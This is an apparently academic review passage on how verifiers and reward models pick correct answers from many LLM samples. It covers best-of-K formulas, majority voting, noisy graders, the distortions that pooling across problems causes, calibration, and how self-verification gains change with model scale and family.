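To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and estimated the ROC curves of several Qwen and Llama verifiers. The curves closely predicted the accuracy of both methods. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for all the verifiers up to three samples and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets but differed noticeably at larger ones.

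These results rule out extrapolating from accuracy alone, but knowing a verifier's error rates can help. Using simulated yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics and coding problems, Iyengar fitted a version of the success formula to 32 samples per problem and predicted accuracy for up to 8,192. The average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. With graded scores on software issues, the formula's error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the power law. Graded scores require estimating how a few top-scoring answers are distributed, which is harder than estimating two error rates.

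### Estimating best-of-K from one pool

As with pass@K, researchers usually estimate best-of-K from one large pool of answers per problem. They score the pool once and calculate how often the top-scoring answer in a random subset would be correct. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, give a formula for this. Sort the n answers from the highest score to the lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Answer i comes top of a subset if the other K − 1 members all rank below it, which can happen in C(n − i − 1, K − 1) ways. So

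best-of-K = Σ αᵢ C(n − i − 1, K − 1) / C(n, K).

Suppose there are five answers and those ranked second and third are correct. Best-of-2 is (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.50 and pass@2 is 0.70, so the shortfall is 0.20. For K = 4, pass@4 is 1, but best-of-4 is only 0.20 because four of the five possible subsets contain the top-ranked answer, which is wrong. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, so yes-or-no verdicts require a rule for ties.

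When K is close to n, the estimate depends almost entirely on the top few answers to each problem. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 128 answers to estimate best-of-64. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how many answers a reliable curve needs. For 100 questions, 64 answers each (6,400 in total) give an unbiased estimate for every K up to 64. But a standard design needs 192,000 answers to give 95% confidence that the whole curve is accurate to within about three points, and the paper's more efficient design used 79,133. One reason is that a rare answer with a very high score can decide the result at K = 64 yet be missing from most small samples.

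### Majority voting as the selector

Majority voting selects an answer without a separate verifier. Shafayat and colleagues use it as the selector when they measure their gap, and they found that it beat single samples on three of their test sets.

The accuracy of a vote depends on p and on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives 408, the correct answer to 17 × 24, in 30% of its samples, so that coverage approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of samples, the vote settles on 408 and the recovered share approaches 1. If the model answers 398 in 40% of its samples, the vote settles on 398, so its accuracy falls towards 0 and the recovered share approaches −0.43.

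In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that as the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. They analysed 256 answers from Llama-3.2-1B to each MATH-500 problem. Single-sample accuracy was about 27% and coverage reached 88%, but voting levelled off at 45% after around 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. On most of the problems that voting solved, therefore, correct answers were in the minority but the wrong ones were split among different answers.

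Some researchers measure the recovered share from the vote's accuracy instead of base accuracy. Yue and Qu report that, by this measure, their selector achieved 12.5% of the possible improvement on the hard geometry problems. The same selector recovered 31% when measured from the single-sample accuracy of 24.2%. The choice matters less for Weaver, which recovered 79% measured from the vote and 82% from base accuracy. Starting from the vote shows how much a trained verifier improves on voting, which doesn't need one, but the resulting shares aren't comparable with those that start from base accuracy.

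A large difference between coverage and voting accuracy doesn't mean that a verifier will gain much. In tests on video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between this difference and a verifier's gain over voting. On TempCompass, where the difference was about 11 points, the verifier scored 9.4 points higher than voting. On MLVU-Test, where the difference was about 14 points, it scored 2.0 points lower, although that loss could be due to chance.

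### A grader with a known error rate

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, controlled the verifier's errors directly. The generator, a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, answered 512 GSM8K questions 32 times each. Hou began with a program that grades answers against the reference solution, then reversed a random share of its verdicts. (Access to the reference makes this a simulation of a verifier, not a usable one.) Base accuracy was 0.209 and coverage was 0.772:

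| Selector | Accuracy | Shortfall | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grader | 0.772 | 0.000 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 | 0.241 | 57% |
| Majority vote | 0.455 | 0.317 | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 0.287 | 0.485 | 14% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 0.211 | 0.561 | 0% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 0.213 | 0.559 | 1% |

A grader that is right 90% of the time loses 43% of the available improvement, and one that is right 70% of the time does much worse than a simple vote. Reversing 10% of verdicts gives T = 0.9 and F = 0.1. On a single problem with a base accuracy of 0.209, this grader would have a precision of 0.70. The measured accuracy is lower, probably because the questions vary in difficulty and the model never answered 23% of them correctly.

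The same grader did far less harm as a training signal. Hou trained the model with reinforcement learning, using each grader's verdicts as the reward. The exact grader raised accuracy on the GSM8K test set from 0.183 to 0.444. With 10% of the verdicts reversed, two training runs reached 0.421 and 0.459, or 91% and 106% of that improvement. These percentages are approximate because the exact grader had only one run. Training averages over many verdicts, and correct answers still earn a higher reward on average, whereas one mistaken verdict can make selection fail. Systematic errors don't average out. Rewarding only the answer's format achieved 16% to 30% of the improvement. A large selection shortfall is therefore weak evidence that a verifier would make a poor training signal, unless its errors are systematic.

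### Stronger generators and larger shortfalls

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested whether models can pick out their own correct answers to 86 AIME problems. With eight samples per problem, GPT-5.4-mini generated a correct answer to 54.7% of the problems and selected one for 41.9%. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of its sampling headroom. If headroom is the gap between base accuracy and 54.7%, base accuracy was about 35%. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. Jain concludes that the shortfall in selecting correct answers grows with capability, because the stronger generator had the larger shortfall.

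A larger shortfall doesn't show that a model is worse at selecting, since the shortfall also depends on how much coverage exceeds base accuracy. These are the results for a single problem with eight samples and the same verifier as before (T = 0.9 and F = 0.3):

| Base accuracy | Coverage | Success | Shortfall | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.337 | 0.131 | 0.206 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | 0.423 | 0.409 | 0.35 |
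| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.750 | 0.247 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.64 |

The shortfall doubles between the first two rows and then almost disappears, although the verifier stays the same. On hard problems, a better generator produces more correct answers that the verifier can fail to select, while on easier ones it leaves fewer wrong answers for the verifier to choose. The claim that the shortfall "widens with capability" can therefore be true for one range of difficulty and false for another.

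If Gemini-3.5-flash is the stronger generator, its larger shortfall comes from coverage. It fails to recover 57% of the difference between coverage and base accuracy, so its shortfall exceeds GPT-5.4-mini's 12.8 points only if that difference is more than 22 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini-3.5-flash recovers a larger share of the difference, but this wouldn't prove better judgement, because the share rises with base accuracy in the table. If GPT-5.4-mini is the stronger generator, coverage is a less convincing explanation for its larger shortfall, because GPT-5.4-mini also recovers a smaller share. But two models can't establish a trend, and GPT-5.4-mini's entire shortfall amounts to 11 problems.

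Yue and Qu also saw the shortfall grow by about two points when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator with the 14-billion-parameter one. Coverage rose by 2.8 points, while selected accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance.

Jain also reports that a stronger model from another family improved selection by 3.5 points and that a weaker one reduced it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, these are differences of only three and two problems. They are consistent with the idea that a verifier should be at least as capable as the generator, but are far too small to confirm it.

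## Averaging over problems of different difficulty

A benchmark mixes problems that a generator nearly always solves with others it nearly always fails. A formula that is exact for one problem can be badly wrong when its inputs are averages over such a mixture. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, has an average success rate of 27% on MATH problems. If it had that rate on every problem, ten samples would give a coverage of 96%. Iyengar gets 61% using the success rates of the individual problems, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

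Averages can mislead about verifiers too. A verifier may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same problem (*within-problem discrimination*). It may also be able to tell problems the generator usually solves from those it usually fails (*between-problem discrimination*), which helps a system decide when to abstain but not which of several answers to one problem to choose. Only within-problem discrimination helps with that choice. Either ability improves a verifier's score on most of the measures in the previous sections if a researcher calculates them from all the answers in a test set at once.

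### A gain of 40 points or none

Suppose a generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test's problems and 10% of the time on the hard half. Suppose also that a verifier accepts every answer to the easy problems and rejects every answer to the hard ones, so it never distinguishes between two answers to the same problem.

Of 1,000 answers spread evenly over the problems, the verifier accepts 450 correct and 50 wrong ones, and rejects 50 correct and 450 wrong ones. Its pooled true positive rate is 0.9 and its pooled false positive rate 0.1. Precision is 0.90 and base accuracy is 0.50, so the filtering gain seems to be 40 percentage points.

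Yet the verifier doesn't help choose an answer to any particular problem. On an easy problem, it accepts every answer, so 90% of the accepted answers are still right. On a hard problem, it rejects every answer, and one picked at random is still right 10% of the time. The average gain per problem is therefore zero. If the system submits nothing when the verifier rejects every answer, and this counts as a failure, accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. The 40-point gain appears because all the accepted answers are to easy problems, compared with half of the answers overall.

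The same verifier is useful to a system that is allowed to abstain. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0, then answering every problem scores 0 on average. Answering only the easy half scores 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 points per problem.

Pooling exaggerates the gain even if a verifier has the same error rates on every problem. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, precision is 0.964 on the easy problems and 0.250 on the hard ones, and the average gain is 10.7 points. Pooled precision is 0.75, which implies a gain of 25 points. Pooling weights each problem by the share of its answers that the verifier accepts, here 84% for easy problems and 36% for hard ones. In general,

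pooled precision − average precision = Cov(acceptance rate, precision) / average acceptance rate,

where Cov is the covariance across problems. Pooling therefore overstates the gain when the verifier accepts more answers to the problems on which its precision is higher.

The error can go the other way if a verifier is more lenient on hard problems. Suppose T = 0.5 and F = 0.25 on the easy half, and T = 1 and F = 0.5 on the hard half. The average gain is 6.5 points, but the pooled gain is 3.7. This is probably the less common case. Zhou and colleagues ranked problems by how often 15 models solved them, and found that true positive rates rose steadily as problems became easier, while true negative rates showed no clear trend. Their case studies suggest that verifiers reject more correct answers on hard problems because they often compare answers with their own solutions, which are more likely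 to be wrong on those problems. Verifiers therefore accept more answers on easy problems both because more of the answers are correct and because they recognise more of the correct ones.

### When the verifier accepts nothing

An average over problems needs a rule for problems on which the verifier rejects every answer. In the half-easy, half-hard example, the choice of rule changes the result by as much as 25 points, and pooling adds another 20:

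| Calculation | Accuracy after filtering | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all accepted answers | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Average over problems, using the dataset's base accuracy if none is accepted | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Average over problems, using a random answer to the same problem if none is accepted | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Average over problems, counting a failure if none is accepted | 0.45 | −0.05 |

In their appendix, Lu and colleagues use the calculation in the top row, deriving precision from the solver's accuracy and the verifier's true and false positive rates over a whole dataset. With unlimited resampling, accuracy on a single problem equals the precision for that problem. Accuracy over a dataset is therefore the average of the per-problem precisions, which is lower than the pooled precision in most of the examples above.

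Lu and colleagues' resampling experiment does not pool rates across problems. If the verifier rejects all ten attempts, the experiment keeps the last one, which in the example is equivalent to submitting a random answer. The verifier that only recognises easy problems would produce no gain in this experiment, compared with a predicted 40 points. The verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on every problem would produce a gain of 10.6 points, compared with a predicted 25. The correlation they report between predicted and measured gains could be high despite such overestimates if the overestimates were roughly proportional across pairs of models. The gains calculated earlier for GPT-4o on AIME solutions (9.0 and 4.5 points) also came from pooled rates, so they probably overestimate what the judge adds on a given problem.

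Zhou and colleagues average over problems. They describe the fallback as a random choice from the unfiltered answers, which is the third row of the table, but their notation sets the result to the generator's average over the whole dataset, which is the second row. The description makes more sense. Implemented literally, the notation would reward a verifier for rejecting every answer to a hard problem, because the dataset average is higher than the generator's accuracy on that problem.

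Iyengar counts an empty result as a failure, which is why filtering a single attempt at each software issue reduced the success rate by 7.4 points in the previous section's example. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the same verdicts would not have lowered the rate, because the only attempt is also the last one and would be submitted anyway. A coding agent could reasonably withhold rejected work, as under Iyengar's rule, or always submit something, as under Lu and colleagues', so a paper needs to report which rule it uses.

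### Pooled and within-problem AUC

Graded scores don't avoid the problem. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, but in a pooled calculation the two almost always belong to different problems. If a test has n problems with equally many answers to each, the share of pairs that come from the same problem is

average of p(1 − p) / [n × p̄(1 − p̄)],

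where p̄ is the average base accuracy. This is at most 1/n. With 100 problems, half easy and half hard as above, it is 0.36%, so pooled AUC measures little except how well the scores compare answers to different problems. A verifier that gives 1 to every easy answer and 0 to every hard one has a pooled AUC of 0.90 and a within-problem AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing (ties count as half).

Iyengar calculated both kinds of AUC for a language model that scores software patches, using 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues. Pooled AUC was 0.79 and within-task AUC was 0.75. An issue's average patch score correlated at 0.59 with the share of attempts that solved it, so the scores reflected difficulty. Even so, the model kept most of its ability to tell correct patches from incorrect ones when comparing patches for the same issue.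 If AUC were the same on every issue, the within-task figure implies that picking the higher-scoring of two patches would close 50% of the gap between base accuracy and coverage, while the pooled figure implies 58%.

Pooling did more damage when Iyengar used it to forecast how much the nine judge calls described in the previous section would gain over one on GPQA. These are the gains in percentage points:

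| Samples per question | Measured gain | Forecast from pooled judge error rates | Forecast from each question's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |

Both forecasts came from a pilot with 32 samples per question, which used different questions from the final test. The judges' true and false positive rates varied with question difficulty (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65), and pooling erases this relationship. Replacing the assumed distribution of difficulty with a more flexible one did not correct the overestimate.

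Pooled rates can also lead to bad decisions. Iyengar used them to choose an acceptance threshold for the software patches, and the resulting success rates were on average 2.4 points below those of the best thresholds. Allowing the verifier's error rates to vary between issues reduced this loss to 0.3 points. A fixed threshold of 0.5, which involves no calibration, lost 2.6 points, only 0.2 more than the pooled rates.

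### Calibration and weighted voting

A confidence score is *calibrated* if answers with a confidence of 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels. In the example, a score that gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same problem. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, use a similar thought experiment to argue that the usual tests of confidence scores don't measure the ability needed to select an answer.

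Their alternative is *within-question discrimination* (WQD). For each question, they pair every correct answer with every wrong one. WQD is the fraction of all these pairs, pooled across questions, in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. With 30 answers per question, a question that the model gets right half the time contributes 225 pairs, one with a single correct answer contributes 29, and one with no correct answers contributes none. This weighting suits selection because, if no scores are tied, choosing the more confident of two answers raises average accuracy by (2 × WQD − 1) times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy on a question.

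Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They used confidence to weight a majority vote: each answer's vote counted in proportion to e^(c/T), where c is its confidence and T here is a tuned constant that controls how much confidence matters. They then counted how many samples an ordinary vote needed to match a weighted vote with ten. The table gives averages over all the models and datasets. Lower is better for calibration error and for the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 or 0):

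| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Brier score | WQD | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of stating 1 when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated measure saves the fewest samples. WQD ranks all four measures in the order of their savings, though a random ranking would do so one time in 24. The most useful measure also comes second on both calibration error and Brier score, so these scores are more uninformative than misleading here. The published definition gives no credit for ties, and a measure that can only be 0 or 1 must produce many, so the 52.2% may depend on how the researchers handled them.

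The 46% saving in samples corresponds to a small improvement in accuracy. With ten samples each, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate than the ordinary vote, in relative terms. Accuracy rises so slowly with extra votes that the ordinary vote needs many more samples to match a small improvement.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict whether an answer is correct from a model's internal activations just before it answers. On four sets of factual questions, the probe's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But its within-question AUC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, and on every dataset it was 0.07 to 0.24 below the pooled AUC. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was about as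 accurate as majority voting.

Xi and colleagues then trained models to state the probe's scores as their confidence. On unfamiliar question sets, Qwen3-14B's calibration error was 0.113 when the target for each training answer was its own score, and 0.099 when the target was the average score for all the answers to its question. Discarding the differences between answers to the same question slightly improved calibration, although choosing among those answers depends entirely on these differences.

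In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that better calibration improves selection. Their verifier examines all the sampled answers to a problem together instead of scoring each one separately. On AIME problems, its Brier score was half that of a probe that scores answers separately. On AMC 12, an easier competition, it selected a correct answer from 64 samples 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. However, seeing all the answers could help a verifier both judge how hard a problem is and pick the right answer, so these results don't show that better calibration caused the better selection.

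Another comparison by Kim and colleagues suggests that a probe's pooled AUC can fall without the probe getting worse at selecting answers. Weighted voting adds up the probe's scores for matching answers and rescales them so that they total 1 for each problem, which removes some of the information about difficulty. On MATH, this lowered the probe's pooled AUC from 0.879 to 0.835. But they report that weighted voting made selection worse only on the two hardest of their five benchmarks, which did not include MATH. They don't report a within-problem AUC, which would test their argument more directly.

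Calibration across problems matters more for the other use they propose, stopping generation as soon as any answer scores above a threshold. The threshold is the same for every problem, so generation would stop too early on hard problems if the verifier gave high scores to wrong answers to those problems.

### Samples per problem and error bars

A researcher who has only one answer per problem can't separate the two kinds of discrimination, because no problem has two answers to compare. If the single round of verification that Lu and colleagues recommend covers only one answer per problem, researchers can't use it to measure how much of the verifier gain comes from recognising easy problems.

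A verifier can improve on picking a sampled answer at random only if some of the samples are right and some are wrong. When the generator is right 10% of the time, ten samples have a 65% chance of including both kinds, and 64 samples almost always do. At a success rate of 1%, even 64 samples include a correct answer less than half the time. Within-problem AUC is undefined when a problem's samples are all right or all wrong, so a study has to leave these problems out of that calculation. They should stay in the average gain, where each counts as zero if the system falls back on a random answer. Dropping them would overstate the average benefit of a useful verifier.

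The verifier's acceptance rates and precision should likewise be computed for each problem before averaging. If there are too few answers per problem for reliable rates, a statistical model can share information between problems while letting the rates vary. Iyengar does this for the software patches by estimating how much each issue raises or lowers the scores of all its patches.

Error bars have to reflect the number of problems as well as the number of answers. With n problems and m answers to each, the standard error of base accuracy is

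√{[Var(p) + average of p(1 − p) / m] / n},

where Var(p) is the variance of base accuracy across problems. For 100 problems drawn at random from the half-easy, half-hard mixture and 64 answers to each, this is 4.0 percentage points. Treating the 6,400 answers as independent gives 0.6 points. Ten times as many answers to the same problems would leave the true standard error at 4.0, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in the test.

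A *bootstrap* can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing problems at random with replacement, keeping all the answers to each problem together, and recalculating the result. Xi and colleagues resample problems in this way. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead draw 500 sets of answers within each problem. This is a good way to estimate average accuracy with fewer samples, but it keeps the problems fixed, so the spread of the results would not show how much they depend on the choice of problems.

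The average gain can be estimated much more precisely than either of the accuracies it compares if the researcher subtracts them within each problem before averaging, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. For the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3, the gain is 6.4 points on easy problems and 15.0 on hard ones, while their base accuracies differ by 80 points. With the same 100 problems and 64 answers to each, the standard error of the average gain is less than one point.

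## Comparing models: when generator and verifier change together

Even a precisely measured gain is hard to compare between models that check their own answers, because changing the model changes both the generator and the verifier. A stronger model is right more often, so p rises. T and F can change too, because the model's mistakes may be harder to detect, it may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may accept answers more or less readily.

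Suppose a small model gains 25 points from filtering its own answers and a larger one gains only 6.4. Two quite different large models fit that result:

| | p | T | F | L | Verification accuracy | Filtering gain | Headroom-relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Large model 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
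| Large model 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.064 | 0.21 |

Large model 1 verifies exactly as well as the small model but has fewer mistakes to remove. Large model 2 accepts more than twice the share of its wrong answers that the small model does. Reporting p, T and F distinguishes the two cases, but it doesn't explain why F is higher in the last row. Large model 2 may make mistakes that are harder to detect, or it may be more inclined to accept answers in general. To find out which, a researcher has to change the model in one role and keep the other fixed.

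The direction of a trend can depend on the metric. Davidson and colleagues compared different sizes of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on factual questions, and found that verification accuracy minus generation accuracy tends to grow as the models get smaller. Guessing would produce some of this increase, since smaller models know fewer facts but can still guess the answers to yes-or-no questions correctly. The largest Gemini 3 model judged correct and wrong statements about equally well. The smaller Gemini 3 models and all the GPT 5.4 models were more lenient, judging correct statements more accurately than wrong ones.

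### The relative gap and training compute

Song and colleagues found the opposite trend in mathematics. They tested base models from 2023 and 2024, which had not been further trained to follow instructions, on 1,320 GSM8K questions and 5,000 MATH problems. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once.

With some verification methods, notably written marks out of 10, the headroom-relative gap rose with training compute. Song and colleagues suggest that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend. When they repeated the GSM8K test on the Qwen-1.5 family at two other sampling temperatures, the relative gap again rose with training compute, except for one model at the higher temperature.

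They describe the rise as monotonic, but their GSM8K table contains an exception. When Qwen-1.5 models keep answers with a mark of 8 or more, the relative gap falls from 6.9% at 4 billion parameters to 5.5% at 7 billion, before reaching 15.0% at 72 billion. They also conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves. The results from written verdicts fit this conclusion, but with multiple-choice scores the smallest Qwen-2 model gained nearly twice as much as the largest.

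The trend was less reliable in instruction-trained models. It was absent in Qwen-1.5-Chat on GSM8K and in Qwen-2.5-Instruct on MATH. Llama-2-Chat did show it, but that family has only three models. Song and colleagues regard this as a reason to study base models, because instruction training adds other influences. The trend may therefore not hold for the models most people use.

Motwani and colleagues nonetheless later cited it to explain why they expected their story-writing method, which trains a model on its own comparisons, to work better at larger scale. The trained model's win rate against its untrained version did rise with scale, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. But larger models may simply learn more from the same feedback, so the win rates are only indirect evidence about the gap.

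### How much of the trend comes from base accuracy

Some of this trend would appear even if larger models were no better at judging answers, because base accuracy generally rises with training compute and, at a constant L, the headroom-relative gain rises with it. A rough estimate of L shows how much. Writing r for the filtering gain divided by 1 − p, and rearranging the formula for the headroom-relative gain,

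L − 1 = r / (p(1 − r)).

For Qwen-1.5 72B, p is 0.7455 and the gain from written yes-or-no verdicts on GSM8K is 3.55 points. That makes r 0.139 and L about 1.22. The table gives the same calculation for the other Qwen-1.5 models, except the smallest, whose gain was practically zero. The last two columns give the results if every model had an L of 1.14, which is about the average of the six:

| Size | Base accuracy | Gain (points) | Gain / headroom | Implied L | Gain if L = 1.14 | Gain / headroom if L = 1.14 |
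|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.58 | 2.4% | 1.07 | 2.95 | 4.4% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.36 | 4.7% | 1.10 | 3.27 | 6.6% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.07 | 8.7% | 1.18 | 3.24 | 6.9% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.79 | 5.0% | 1.08 | 2.97 | 8.2% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.07 | 10.3% | 1.16 | 2.66 | 9.0% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.55 | 13.9% | 1.22 | 2.41 | 9.5% |

When L is constant, the relative gain rises at every step but the absolute gain does not, which is the pattern Song and colleagues report. The pattern alone is therefore not evidence that larger models are better judges.

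The implied L rises with model size, but unevenly, as the 7B model has a higher value than the 14B and 32B models. Between 1.8B and 72B, the relative gain grows nearly sixfold and L − 1 grows threefold. Higher base accuracy accounts for the remaining factor of two.

In the other five families in the same table, L rises at every step, for example from 1.01 to 1.19 in Qwen-2 and from 1.02 to 1.17 in Llama-2. Larger base models therefore seem to judge their own answers better, but not by much. The highest value among the 21 models is 1.24, for Llama-3 70B. The absolute gain from yes-or-no verdicts also rises with size in four of the six families. Song and colleagues based their conclusion about absolute gaps on plots of the other three verification methods.

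This calculation is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard. Differences in difficulty leave less for a filter to gain, so the true values of L are probably higher. The published relative gaps provide a check. For written verdicts, they appear to be averages of per-problem ratios. When L is close to 1, such an average depends mainly on average accuracy and very little on how accuracy varies between problems. Using the published gaps in place of r gives L values of 1.14, 1.18, 1.31, 1.13, 1.26 and 1.37, which rise and fall in the same places as the first estimates. These values may still be too low for the larger models, because they always solve a larger share of the problems, and no filter can raise accuracy on those.

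### Changing one role at a time

Song and colleagues also varied the generator and the verifier separately, using Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models. With the generator fixed, the absolute gap grew with the verifier's training compute. This supports the claim that larger models are better judges more strongly than the self-verification trend does, because base accuracy stays the same when only the verifier changes.

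With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator got stronger, which they attribute to stronger models' mistakes being harder to detect. For Qwen-2, some of this decline could come from base accuracy alone, because the larger models' base accuracies are well above the level at which the gain peaks. Base accuracy doesn't explain the decline for Llama-2, whose three models have base accuracies of 12%, 22% and 48% on GSM8K. If L were constant, the gain would have been larger for the strongest model than for the weakest, unless L was above 8. The decline for Llama-2 therefore suggests that L fell.

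Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. They found that verifiers accept more correct answers on easier problems and reject fewer wrong answers from stronger generators. The generator had a much smaller effect on T, which was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators.

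A model that is better at solving problems is usually better at verifying answers too, but how much better depends on the problems. On medium-difficulty problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own success rate. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65. On easy problems, it varied widely among verifiers with similar success rates of around 90% or more. Two models can therefore appear equally good at verifying on one test and very different on another.

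The choice of generator has a similar effect on comparisons between verifiers. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, and found that GPT-4o's advantage was largest with weak and medium generators on problems of medium difficulty. When the answers came from Qwen2.5-72B, gains peaked at only about 10 points. Testing the two verifiers only on a strong generator's answers could easily make them seem interchangeable.

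Errors in marking could exaggerate the effect of generator strength on F. Suppose the answer key wrongly marks 1% of a generator's answers as incorrect. These answers, which a good verifier should accept, make up 2% of the answers marked wrong for a generator that scores 50%, but 20% for one that scores 95%. Zhou and colleagues added a language model as a second marker to reduce these errors.

### Subtler mistakes or a more lenient verifier

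Iyengar confirmed an earlier finding that F rises with generator strength when the verifier is a set of software tests. The verifier was the original tests of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A much more extensive set of tests determined which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, F and single-sample accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97. The tests were the same for every model, so F must rise because the stronger models' wrong programs contain mistakes that the original tests are less likely to trigger.

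Reward models gave a different result. Iyengar compared how often wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B passed a fixed threshold on 19 reward models. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on only 9 of the 19, about what would be expected by chance. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong, so more of its wrong answers passed the fixed threshold. Iyengar tested only one pair of generators, both from the same family, and other pairs may differ in how detectable their mistakes are.

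A similar shift could explain some of the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose verifiers gave yes-or-no verdicts. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, F rose from 0.32 when Llama-3.1-8B generated the answers to 0.83 when Qwen3-32B did. Suppose T was 0.95 with the weaker generator, and the verdicts came from hidden scores that were normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong answers. Lowering the threshold until F reached 0.83 would then raise T to 0.999 without changing how well the verifier ranks answers. We can't rule this out from the published rates, because T was close to 1 for strong generators.

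L is lower whether the verifier is more lenient or the mistakes are subtler, so the cause makes no difference to a system that has to use the verdicts as they are. It matters to someone who could adjust the verifier, because a stricter threshold would correct for leniency but would not make subtle mistakes easier to detect. Graded scores are needed to tell the two causes apart.

### Verifying across model families

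Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison covers 21 *post-trained* models (models trained further after their initial training on text) from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each model judged answers from itself, other models in its family and models in other families.

Models that were better at solving problems also verified answers more accurately, but they did not gain more from checking their own answers. Gains were smallest for self-verification and largest when models verified answers from other families. F changed in a similar way. As solving accuracy rose, models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

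Comparing gains makes a strong verifier look more useful on other families' answers than on its own. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, while the other families include much weaker models, some with only 0.5 billion parameters. A verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 gains 6 points on its own answers if 90% of them are right, but about 25 points on answers from generators that are right 30% or 50% of the time. It would seem four times as useful to other families even though it isn't biased towards its own answers.

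Base accuracy isn't part of the formula for F, so it can't directly explain the rise in F. Subtler mistakes could explain it, since in self-verification the generator gets stronger along with the verifier, whereas the generators from other families stay nearly the same.

Lu and colleagues found better evidence of bias in a further analysis of 108 pairs of models from different families. They used numerical representations of the text to measure how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted and the less it gained. The pattern remained when they instead used the probability that the verifier would assign to the solver's text, and subtracted each solver's average across verifiers. The subtraction removes most of the differences between solvers, including their accuracy and the subtlety of their mistakes. Differences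 between verifiers could still contribute to the pattern, for instance if models that assign high probability to most text also accept most answers.

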